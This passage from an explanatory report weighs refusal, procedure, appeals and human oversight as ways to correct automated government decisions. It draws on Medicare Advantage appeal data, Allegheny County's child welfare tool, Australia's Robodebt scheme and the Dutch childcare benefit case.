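Supporters of appeals, audits, local boards and lawsuits disagree about who should correct a government system, but they agree that better correction is worth paying for. Two groups of critics doubt this. Advocates of refusal argue that governments should not deploy some systems at all, because no later remedy can repair the harm or because the predictions are unsound. Critics of procedure argue that hearings and reviews are expensive, delay help to people in need, and mostly benefit those who know how to use them. They add that each new human reviewer brings back the inconsistency that automation could have reduced.

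### Predicting what people will do

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue for refusing one kind of system, in which machine learning predicts something about a person's future and an agency uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. One example is a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The definition excludes software that applies written eligibility rules. It also excludes a model that forecasts crime by neighbourhood, because the model makes no decision about an individual. HMRC's travel match would be excluded too, because it concerned where families had already gone.

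Predictions are much harder to appeal against than claims about the past. Tina Pearson could show that she had never moved to Spain, but someone predicted to commit a crime has no false claim to disprove. If the agency detains that person, nobody will find out whether they would have committed the crime.

The paper's example of hip and knee replacements shows how many people this could affect. Economists had suggested using predictions of who would soon die to decide which Medicare patients should get the surgery. By their own figures, turning away the riskiest 10% would have avoided 10,512 operations on people who soon died, but postponed surgery for 38,533 who would have lived. Almost four in five of those turned away would have survived, and none could have proved at an appeal that they would.

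Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples of such systems, and studied eight that were widespread and had serious consequences. The eight included public systems and private ones, such as tools for hiring and lending. Seven flaws recurred. The table applies them to one of the eight, Allegheny County's child welfare tool. When someone reports a concern about a child, the tool estimates how likely the child is to enter foster care or be reported again within two years. The score helps staff decide whether to investigate the family.

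| Flaw | What goes wrong | Evidence from Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a remedy | An accurate prediction does not show what would help | The score cannot distinguish poverty, which money could relieve, from abuse |
| Wrong target | The model predicts what is easy to measure | It predicts foster care and repeat reports, not mistreatment itself |
| Unrepresentative data | The model learns from different people than it scores | The data cover people who use public services, not those who pay for private therapy |
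| Limits to prediction | Much of what happens to people is unpredictable | In a separate study with thousands of data points on each child, machine learning did about as well as simple models |
| Unequal performance | Errors fall more heavily on some groups, and no model can meet every definition of fairness | Recommendations differed more by race than before, with a 20% gap between Black and white children |
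| Weak means of challenge | Proper explanations and reviews use up the savings | A glitch produced wrong scores, but families did not know and could not correct them |
| Changed behaviour | People adapt once they know what counts | Parents may avoid seeking support, and a hostile neighbour can affect the score with nuisance calls |

The developers had compared the tool's accuracy to a mammogram's. They later found that their estimates were too optimistic because of data leakage: the model was tested with information it would not have in real use. That weakens the main reason for using the tool, and the racial gap is also a serious finding.

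Some of the other flaws would remain if the county switched the tool off, because staff who screen calls can also mistake poverty for neglect or believe a malicious neighbour. Staff often disagreed with the tool's recommendations, so the racial gap in those recommendations does not measure the gap in final decisions. The county also makes the opposite mistake of leaving a child in danger, and that child is in no position to appeal. Whether the county should refuse the tool therefore depends on how well staff would do without it.

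Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems, though the partial evidence sometimes came from similar systems or from their own analysis. They do not claim that every such system must fail, and eight prominent cases could not show that. They argue that a predictive system should be presumed illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws, and they supply 27 questions for developers to answer. They ask more of systems that impose burdens, have severe consequences or leave people no alternative, as government systems often do. Amsterdam applied a similar standard when it ended Smart Check because the city could not rule out discrimination.

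An agency that refuses a predictive model still needs another way to decide. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities mostly used broad categories, such as health workers and older people, instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. People could tell roughly when their turn would come and argue publicly about the order. For scarce places or grants, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they accept that a lottery would be wrong for bail.

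### What the European Union has banned

The EU's AI Act puts part of this view into law. *Article 5* of the act lists practices that are illegal however good the appeals process is. Three of the bans matter most to governments:

- Social scoring, where an authority rates people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies.
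- Predicting that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits.
- Live facial recognition by police in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person.

The EU's bans on AI practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from August 2026. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the banned practices violate fundamental rights by their nature, so a social score would be illegal even if it were perfectly accurate.

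The bans are also narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the act does not prohibit all crime prediction. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. The ban on crime prediction would probably not cover a European version of the Allegheny tool, because entering foster care is not an offence. It is less clear whether the ban on social scoring would apply, since the tool used records of therapy and public assistance to help decide whom to investigate for child abuse. A regulator would have to judge the particular system, as the German Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* says of all the bans.

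Wang and colleagues would make developers justify a predictive system before using it. The EU instead permits any practice that is not on its list of bans, though many permitted systems must meet other requirements. Only new legislation can extend the list. When the Commission consulted member states in 2025, most saw no need for changes because they had so little experience of the bans. Legislators nevertheless added two bans in July 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers to potentially lasting psychological harm, which fits the argument that some damage cannot be repaired. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December as the date the new bans take effect. Neither ban concerns official decisions about people.

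### Officials who disagree about like cases

In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of US Social Security disability benefits, the law professor Jerry Mashaw made an early case against relying on hearings. He distinguished three ideals of a fair decision: an agency applying its programme accurately and efficiently under clear rules, a professional treating the claimant as a client, and a judge weighing what the claimant deserves. Mashaw thought the first, which he called bureaucratic rationality, suited a mass programme best.

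Most claims never reached a hearing, so Mashaw thought lawyers who concentrated on hearings were focusing on a minor part of the system. Greenberg's hostile review, *Mashaw, Bureaucratic Justice* (1984), quotes him as calling reform by courts and legislatures "wrongheaded". He wanted managers to control the standards that hearing judges applied. But he also suggested interviewing claimants when the agency reconsidered their cases, paying for their representation, and using panels of professionals. His aim was to improve the first decision, which also helps people who would never appeal.

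Greenberg was a judge who heard these appeals, and he thought the book dangerous. Yet his own figures support Mashaw's complaint about inconsistency. Judges reversed the agency in just over half of cases overall, but individual rates ran from 10% to 90%. Caseloads may have differed, with stronger cases in some regions than in others. But chance alone is unlikely to explain so wide a range, because about 320,000 hearing requests were divided among just over 800 judges, giving each judge hundreds of cases. Some claimants probably won or lost because of which judge heard their case.

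This inconsistency arose within the correction mechanism. When a government adds hearings to make an automated system fairer, two people with the same condition may now get different results. An Australian department recently defended standard results from an aged care algorithm on similar grounds.

Greenberg instead concluded from the same figures that the appeals body should publish decisions that bind later judges, to make hearings more consistent and guide the agency too. That seems a better answer to the spread than abolishing hearings, because an agency can be consistent and still be wrong. Colorado's benefits software, for example, applied the same unlawful limits to every breast cancer patient. Administrative Law Matters' *Thinking about Administrative Justice* finds Mashaw's ideals extremely useful for judging how officials make decisions, but less useful for correcting wrong ones.

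### Procedure as a cost

Bagley (2019) argues more broadly in *The Procedure Fetish* that the procedures in American administrative law may each look reasonable, but together they take staff away from other work and create bottlenecks. At the White House, for example, about four dozen people review between 415 and 831 significant agency actions a year. Delay also gives opponents time to organise. About one in three legal challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground, so agencies spend time protecting themselves against lawsuits that may never come.

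Bagley also thinks procedure favours those who can afford to use it. Companies flood agencies with evidence about what a new rule would cost, while the people the rule would protect often lack the money and technical knowledge to respond. An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reports that "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka, who want government to get more done, have adopted his argument.

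Most of this concerns how agencies make regulations, so it is only indirect evidence about benefit appeals, but the disability programme shows something similar. Greenberg complained that it rewarded persistence, because judges awarded benefits to more than half of the claimants who reached them, while less determined ones accepted a refusal. The law professor Richard Pierce later proposed abolishing the judges' stage, according to a critical reply published by the Cato Institute.

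Bagley's main point is that procedure favours the status quo. This helps people who already receive benefits, because it delays any cut, which is why *Goldberg* required a hearing before New York stopped welfare payments. But delay hurts first-time applicants, who go without the money while they wait. An agency could therefore reasonably require a slow, careful review before its software cuts off a benefit, and let the same software approve applications at once.

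Bagley accepts that procedure has benefits and does not want to abolish it. He describes the choice as a balance between efficiency, legal rights and public accountability, and admits that there is little good evidence on how most procedures affect that balance. This lack of evidence weakens the case for adding safeguards out of habit and, equally, the case for removing them on the assumption that they do nothing.

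### How each side answers the other

Advocates of refusal say the cost of procedure supports their case, because an agency that cannot afford to let people challenge its system properly never really saved money by using it. Suppose software saves £30 of staff time on each of 10,000 decisions, or £300,000 in all. If 1,000 people bring challenges that each cost £250 more to review than a challenge to an official's decision, only £50,000 of the saving remains, and 1,200 challenges would eliminate it. Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory means of challenge in any of the eight systems they examined, and suggest that the expense may be the reason.

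Critics of procedure can reply that refusal has a status quo bias too. Making a developer answer 27 questions is also a procedure, and while she answers them, officials carry on as before without having to justify themselves. If those officials vary as much as the disability judges did, refusing a better system means that more people get wrong decisions. This reply is strong when the system is better, but it does not justify using a system that violates people's rights no matter how well it works.

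Wang and colleagues reply persuasively that an agency may not need a complicated model to be consistent. In one study they cite, a formula using two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. People with little or no criminal justice expertise did as well as COMPAS. An agency can publish a short formula, apply it to everyone and let people check the result, which would also meet much of Mashaw's concern. But simple rules can ignore relevant circumstances and favour whichever groups lobbied for them.

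### What to find out about a system

The two views lead to different choices depending on the facts. In the table, light procedure means a quick staff check and a simple appeal, and heavy procedure means outside scrutiny before launch and a full hearing for anyone who wants one.

| Question | Favours refusal | Favours light procedure | Favours heavy procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo a mistake? | No, and the harm is grave | Yes, quickly and fully | Only partly, or after a long wait |
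| What could an affected person disprove? | Nothing, because the decision rests on a prediction about her | A simple fact in her record | Disputed facts or a judgement about her circumstances |
| How does it compare with officials or a simple rule? | No better | More accurate for every group | Better overall, but worse for some groups |

For many systems, an agency can test whether the software is worth using by giving the same old files to several officials working separately, to the software, and to a simple rule. If the officials disagree widely and the software is usually right, the case for using it is strong. If the simple rule does as well as the software, the agency should probably use the rule. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose questions that make developers consider and record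 whether a prediction task is legitimate.

Predictions are harder to test on old files, because earlier decisions affected what happened next. One hospital model learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to be readmitted. They had done well because doctors tended to put them in intensive care, so a hospital that relied on the model might have withheld the care that protected them. In Allegheny County, investigating a family can itself make foster care more likely, which makes the original score look correct. The county would need to compare what happened to similar children with and without the tool, and to look for mistreatment that never led to foster care. Until it has that evidence, the racial gap and inflated accuracy estimates are good reasons not to rely on the score.

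## Do wronged people appeal, and do reviewers change the result?

Supporters of appeals and supporters of independent oversight disagree partly about how often people challenge wrong decisions and how often reviewers then correct them. If both usually happen, a government can leave much of the correction to appeals. If most people don't appeal, someone else has to look for their cases.

Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the part of America's public health insurance run by private insurers. The government pays insurers a fixed amount per patient, so they can earn more by refusing care. They must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers, but they can make doctors ask for approval first, and they use AI to review some of these requests. The figures below cover all refusals, with or without AI, so they are evidence about appeals, not about the software's accuracy.

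### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

In 2024 insurers decided nearly 53 million requests and refused 7.7% of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019. The overturn rate, meaning the share of decided appeals that changed the original decision, was 80.7%. That works out at about 380,000 successful appeals, and about 3.6 million refusals that nobody challenged. (Patients in WISeR, the pilot in traditional Medicare, cannot appeal a refused request at all.)

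The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) looked more closely at requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They refused 12% of requests, with individual insurers' rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed refusals.

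Insurers often hire contractors to answer requests. One of them, naviHealth, belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth and handled half of the nursing facility requests. It refused 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

LeadingAge, an association of care providers, reports in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that naviHealth uses an algorithm, and treats the 97% overturn rate as the error rate of such tools. The figures do not support that, because they cover only the refusals that somebody appealed, and the overturn rate was very high without naviHealth too. If naviHealth's patients appealed about as often as everyone else, insurers must have overturned roughly 92% of the other appealed refusals.

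### What a high overturn rate hides

At the rates in the study, patients appeal 18 of every 100 refusals of a nursing facility place, and insurers reverse about 17 of those 18. Nobody reviews the other 82. The table shows what share of all the mistakes the appeals would correct, under three assumptions about those 82. It counts every reversal as a corrected mistake.

| Share of the 82 that were wrong | Mistakes nobody appealed | All mistakes | Share that appeals corrected |
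|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 78 | 95 | 18% |
| 30% | 25 | 42 | 41% |
| 10% | 8 | 25 | 68% |

The overturn rate is 95% in every row, so we can't use it to work out which row is right. Doctors and patients probably appeal when they expect to win, so the refusals they don't appeal would be wrong less often. But some people don't appeal because they are too ill or confused, and their refusals may be wrong as often as the ones that are appealed.

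Insurers also have reasons to reverse refusals that have little to do with the merits. If an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the insurer's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to reverse its decision than take that risk. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Other refusals may have been reasonable when the insurer made them, because the doctor left out a document and supplied it only on appeal.

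Overturn rates vary widely even within Medicare. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed only 1.6% of refusals in 2024, and Kaiser's overturn rate of 51% was the lowest of the large insurers. Its rate should have been especially high if people appealed only their strongest cases. In traditional Medicare, 28.7% of appeals against refused requests succeeded in 2022. An overturn rate therefore depends on who appeals, what new evidence they bring and what the reviewer has to lose, as well as on how many decisions were wrong.

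To learn how often unappealed decisions are wrong, someone has to review a random sample that includes them. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this for refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked a sample of 250 refused requests, excluding some that did not fit the study, and doctors judged the medical questions. The report estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules for coverage. Insurers reversed only about a fifth of these mistaken refusals within three months, mostly because someone appealed.

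An earlier review had found that insurers overturned about 75% of appealed refusals in 2014–2016. Using that figure as the error rate for all refusals would have overstated the rate more than fivefold, but appeals still missed most of the mistakes. The true error rate in the 2019 sample could plausibly have been anywhere from 9% to 19%. The estimates are also uncertain because Medicare's guidance was too vague to settle whether insurers could lawfully use some of their stricter medical criteria.

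The 13% does not apply to nursing facilities either. Insurers reversed 17 of every 100 nursing facility refusals on appeal alone, so mistakes were probably more common there, unless insurers gave in to many weak appeals. LeadingAge reports that the inspector general plans to examine a sample of case files on care after hospital stays, which could show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

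In one case from the 2019 sample, an insurer refused to pay for a $297 scan for a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient had not first completed six weeks of treatment. Medicare has no such rule, and the reviewing doctors thought the scan was necessary. Insurers reversed every mistaken refusal in the sample that anyone appealed, so an appeal would probably have succeeded.

Sampling also exposed a fault that no patient could have seen. One insurer's software had selected the wrong tax number for a provider and denied a $108 bill. The insurer found the error after HHS OIG asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other bills.

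### Why so few people appeal

In 1980 William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described "naming, blaming, claiming", the three steps that turn an injury into a dispute. A person has to recognise that something has harmed her, hold somebody else responsible, and then ask for a remedy. People drop out at each step, so only a small and unusual selection of injuries reaches a tribunal.

Automated systems can make all three steps harder. A claimant whom a biased model selects for a benefit review may not know that the selection was unfair, so she never names the injury. A patient refused a place in a nursing facility may accept that she is well enough to go home, or blame her doctor's paperwork. Even if she blames the insurer, she may lack the energy to make a claim from a hospital bed.

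Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) helps explain that last step. It divides the burdens of dealing with government into learning costs (finding out what to do), compliance costs (forms, documents and waiting) and psychological costs (such as stress and shame). Tina Pearson faced a learning cost when she had to work out whether HMRC's letter was a scam. Insurers sometimes add needlessly to Medicare patients' compliance costs. HHS OIG found insurers refusing care because doctors had not sent records that the insurers already had.

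The wait may also discourage patients from appealing. LeadingAge reports that nursing facility appeals took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more. Patients usually wait in hospital, where many plans charge them for each day. Going home without the care may seem easier, especially for someone with nobody to help her appeal.

People appeal more often when more is at stake. KFF reports that patients and providers appealed 36% of refusals for long-term care hospitals, where an average stay costs traditional Medicare $43,000. They appealed 31% of refusals for inpatient rehabilitation ($24,000 a stay) and 18% for nursing facilities ($16,000). This fits the idea that people weigh the trouble of appealing against what they could gain, though the providers who appeal may be thinking of their own income.

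An agency should not treat silence as agreement. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied lawsuits over unpaid debts in Los Angeles, where only 6% of the people sued respond and the court can rule by default against those who don't. The researchers audited 188 of these default judgments. In 4% of them, a serious defect, such as the debt being too old, should have stopped the court from ruling for the creditor at all. In 10%, the court should have reduced the sum. The audit shows that people can ignore a claim they could have beaten, although these were private debts and no software had decided the cases.

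One well-designed study tested how to get more people to apply for benefits, rather than to appeal decisions. In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied 30,000 older people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them. Within nine months, 6% of those the researchers did not contact had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter about their likely eligibility and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. The people who responded were, on average, less poor and less ill than those who enrolled unprompted.

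If appeals work the same way, a clear letter and a named helper could raise the appeal rate substantially, but most people, including many of those in greatest need, might still not appeal. An agency can reach them by reviewing their cases without waiting for an appeal, as HMRC did with the suspended child benefit claims.

### Do officials catch a machine's mistakes?

Many governments ask an official to check the software's result before it takes effect, so fewer people should need to appeal. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He concluded that people could not reliably do what the policies asked of them, and that the promise of oversight gave agencies a way to justify flawed tools. He proposed making agencies prove that such checks work. His review predates today's language models, and newer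 experiments have had more mixed results.

One of them supports his pessimism. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The system was either a generic one that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed both equally often, so their oversight did not filter out the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, according to EU Policy Lab (2025).

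Reviewers can also wrongly reject the AI's correct answers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy on an identification task. The public switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one 9.0% of the time, and the cadets did so 3.9% of the time. But both groups failed to follow the AI about 45% of the time when it was right. An agency that simply tells its staff to distrust the software may lead them to reject more of its correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

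The most encouraging evidence comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child entering foster care, but was free to ignore it. In a sample of 4,681, children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

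The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their discussions suggest the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but the trial had no group in which the tool decided alone. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the findings on race are uncertain.

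The tool resembles Allegheny County's, so this trial weakens the case for refusing every predictive system of that kind. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier research in Allegheny County itself, which found that staff reduced the gap between Black and white children from 20% under the tool alone to 9% in the final decisions. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges departed from the recommended bail terms to impose harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

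Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with 19,545 applications at a selective American university. They scored each applicant with two similarly accurate models and randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw. When the scores differed, seeing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. The results are also consistent with an increase of about one percentage point, which would be large given that only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. The experiment tested whether a score influences officials, so it cannot show whether they notice when a score is wrong.

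None of these people was hearing an appeal. A reviewer on appeal starts with a complaint from someone who thinks the decision is wrong, and often sees new evidence too. This may partly explain why insurers reversed nearly all the nursing facility refusals they had to reconsider. The experiments give good reason to doubt that a routine check by staff can replace appeals, but they are weak evidence that appeals fail.

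### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs the authority to replace the result. The Australian government removed aged care assessors' power to override its algorithm. Reviewers who have this authority may still find it hard to use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that advises public caseworkers. One participant in the study worried that caseworkers who disagreed with Avola might be short of time and have to write a justification for quality staff to check.

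A little extra work like this can matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. An agency has good reason to monitor overrides, since they can be harsher on one group, as they were in Kentucky. But if it asks staff for reasons only when they disagree with the software, it encourages them to agree. It could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where they agree.

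Reviewers also need information they can use to check the result independently. Worledge and colleagues tested this with 66 law students, who reviewed debt cases against a checklist of legal requirements. Half of the reviews came from students working alone, and the other half came from students with an AI assistant. The assistant judged each requirement and showed the passages in the court file that supported its answer, so the students could check it themselves. The assisted students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unassisted students would have avoided.

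The right cases also have to reach the reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on testing AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which results go to reviewers. If software sends staff only the cases it rates as uncertain, they will never see its mistakes in the cases it rates as certain. Adding some randomly chosen cases would give them a chance to find some of those mistakes.

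The Los Angeles study also suggests that time matters. Court staff spend about four minutes on each case, with files averaging 55 pages, while the students had up to ten minutes. In a pathology experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. An agency that counts only how often staff defer to software could therefore miss some of the harm from rushing.

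Finally, a reviewer needs enough independence to find against the organisation that made the decision. Medicare Advantage insurers hear the first appeal against their own refusals, and they reverse most of those they review. If KFF is right about their motives, they do so partly because an outside reviewer comes next and losing there harms the insurer. Internal review may therefore work tolerably well when an independent body hears the next appeal. Without one, the organisation has much less to lose by rejecting an appeal.

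An agency can test whether its reviewers have what they need by giving them files with known mistakes and counting how many they catch. In effect, Worledge and colleagues ran this test on the Los Angeles court. The court had granted all 92 requests for judgment in a random sample, including six that the researchers found it should have rejected. The unassisted students rejected 73% of the cases with such serious defects. The students had a checklist and more time than the court's staff, so the comparison does not show that they were better reviewers.

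## Does winning a case change the system?

When an agency loses an appeal because its rule is faulty, it can change the rule, challenge the ruling in a higher court or tribunal, or correct only the winner's case and keep using the rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example of the last response. It relied on income averaging, a simple calculation that involved no machine learning. Tribunal members began rejecting this method in 2016, but the government used it until November 2019.

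### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases working-age benefits on what claimants earn each fortnight, which they report themselves. Tax office records show only what each employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services' software compared the two records. If they did not match and the claimant did not explain why, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and treated the result as the claimant's fortnightly income. This account is from the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

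Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above $150. A casual worker gets no shifts for the first half of the year and claims the benefit. In the second half she earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, and the software spreads it over 26 fortnights.

| Each of the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What the software assumed |
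|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $425 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but the false overpayments come to $5,525 over the 13 fortnights, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

Averaging works for someone whose pay never changes, but many claimants had irregular work. In 2014 the department's analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. To disprove a debt, a casual worker might have needed payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had told claimants to keep them for only six months. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 mismatched files a year, but from September 2016 the department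 sent 20,000 letters a week.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with the legislation, which the department was responsible for. Officials then left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet, and Cabinet approved the scheme without changing the law.

### Rulings that nobody could read

Claimants could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which carried out merits review. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, asked Human Services to answer specific legal questions about a debt and invited it to the hearing, but nobody from the department attended. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, by the tribunal's later president Emilios Kyrou (2024), recounts that the department's written reply skipped two of Carney's questions and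 did not consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt and told the department to recalculate from actual pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain.

Carney ruled against averaging four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times. In September, after almost 40 years of service, he learned that his appointment would not continue. The Commission did not find enough evidence to conclude that anyone had removed him to prevent scrutiny.

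Other members also had doubts. Between 2016 and 2022, members at the tribunal's first tier refused to accept averaged debts in 431 decisions and accepted them in about 114. In some of the 431, they held that averaging was unlawful, while in others they found only that it had not established the debt. The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, noted that the members who accepted the debts had not considered the relevant legal provisions. The count includes decisions made after the scheme ended, so not all 431 could have warned the department in time.

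The department corrected the individual cases it lost and kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this because the tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal would have taken a case to the second tier, which usually did publish. In May 2018 an internal recommendation against one appeal warned that appealing would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department reasoned that it could ignore the rulings because some tribunal members still accepted averaging. But it did not tell those members, or the claimants in front of them, about the cases it had lost, so each claimant had to win the argument again.

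Australian law already required the head of Social Services to pay due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but nobody told the head of the department about these ones. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of Human Services' appeals branch told the Commission her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That may be true, but the 431 rulings averaged fewer than two a week. The branch had also summarised the early averaging cases and sent the summaries to the department's chief lawyer in April and May 2017. The department had enough information to see the pattern, and its lawyers concluded there were no grounds for appeal.

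### The Ombudsman and the unfinished advice

The Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating the whole scheme at the same time, on his own initiative. In early 2017 his office asked Social Services about the legal basis for averaging. Officials withheld the 2014 warning and supplied a newer opinion in which an in-house lawyer called averaging acceptable "as a last resort". When his office pressed them, they handed over the warning but falsely claimed that Human Services had since adjusted the scheme to deal with it.

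The Ombudsman did not get his own legal advice. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme produced accurate debts based on the available information, and that its rules reflected the law. Ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years. An investigation that wrongly clears a system can do more harm than no investigation, because the agency can then quote an independent finding.

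Carney had more influence once he could speak publicly. In 2018 he published an article criticising averaging, and another tribunal member relied on it in a ruling. Worried officials at Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit the department to work out benefits by averaging. Social Services paid the bill but never had the draft finalised, and nobody gave it to the minister or the head of the department. The scheme was still raising debts more than a year later.

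The Ombudsman had a second chance to address legality in early 2019, when he drafted a follow-up report with a section on it. He removed the section after the head of Human Services told him that the legal position was "not uncertain".

### What stopped the scheme

Two claimants, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, applied to the Federal Court for judicial review in 2019. A ruling there would have been public and much harder to ignore. The department recalculated Masterton's debt from other evidence, reduced it to zero and hoped her case would end. Government lawyers had advised that she had a strong argument and had suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. It took five months to send him the question. In September he advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

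On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. The government settled Amato's case later that month, and the court declared that averaged income data could not establish her debt. Neither woman's case produced a contested judgment, so the government seems to have changed its policy mainly to avoid losing in public.

People with debts based on averaging began a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose on a central part of the claim, and the government promised to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. It settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The settlement fund was $112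 million including costs, according to BTW Media. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, after lawyers reopened the settlement using evidence the Commission uncovered.

The delay affected many people. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and 929,000 afterwards, so about four-fifths came after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had, in the Commission's view, become apparent.

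Appeals alone would have got very few of these people their money back, even if every tribunal decision on averaging had favoured the claimant. People who received refunds outnumbered those decisions by about 700 to one.

### When the highest court agrees with the agency

Dutch parents challenged the tax office over a benefit that covered most of the cost of childcare and left them to pay the rest. The tax office read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share for a year were entitled to no benefit for that year.

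Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit was €8,000, and a mother could prove she had paid only €1,800 of her own €2,000 share. If the tax office had reduced the benefit in proportion to the unproven €200, she would have had to repay €160, but under its reading she owed the full €8,000.

A machine-learning model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk helped choose which applications to check. But the rule that ruined people was an interpretation of the statute, and officials could have applied it without software.

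Many parents appealed and lost. The Council of State's judicial division, the highest court for these cases, upheld the strict reading for years. It reversed its position only on 23 October 2019, ruling that the tax office could award benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had proved and could consider the parent's circumstances before recovering money. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to its earlier position for too long.

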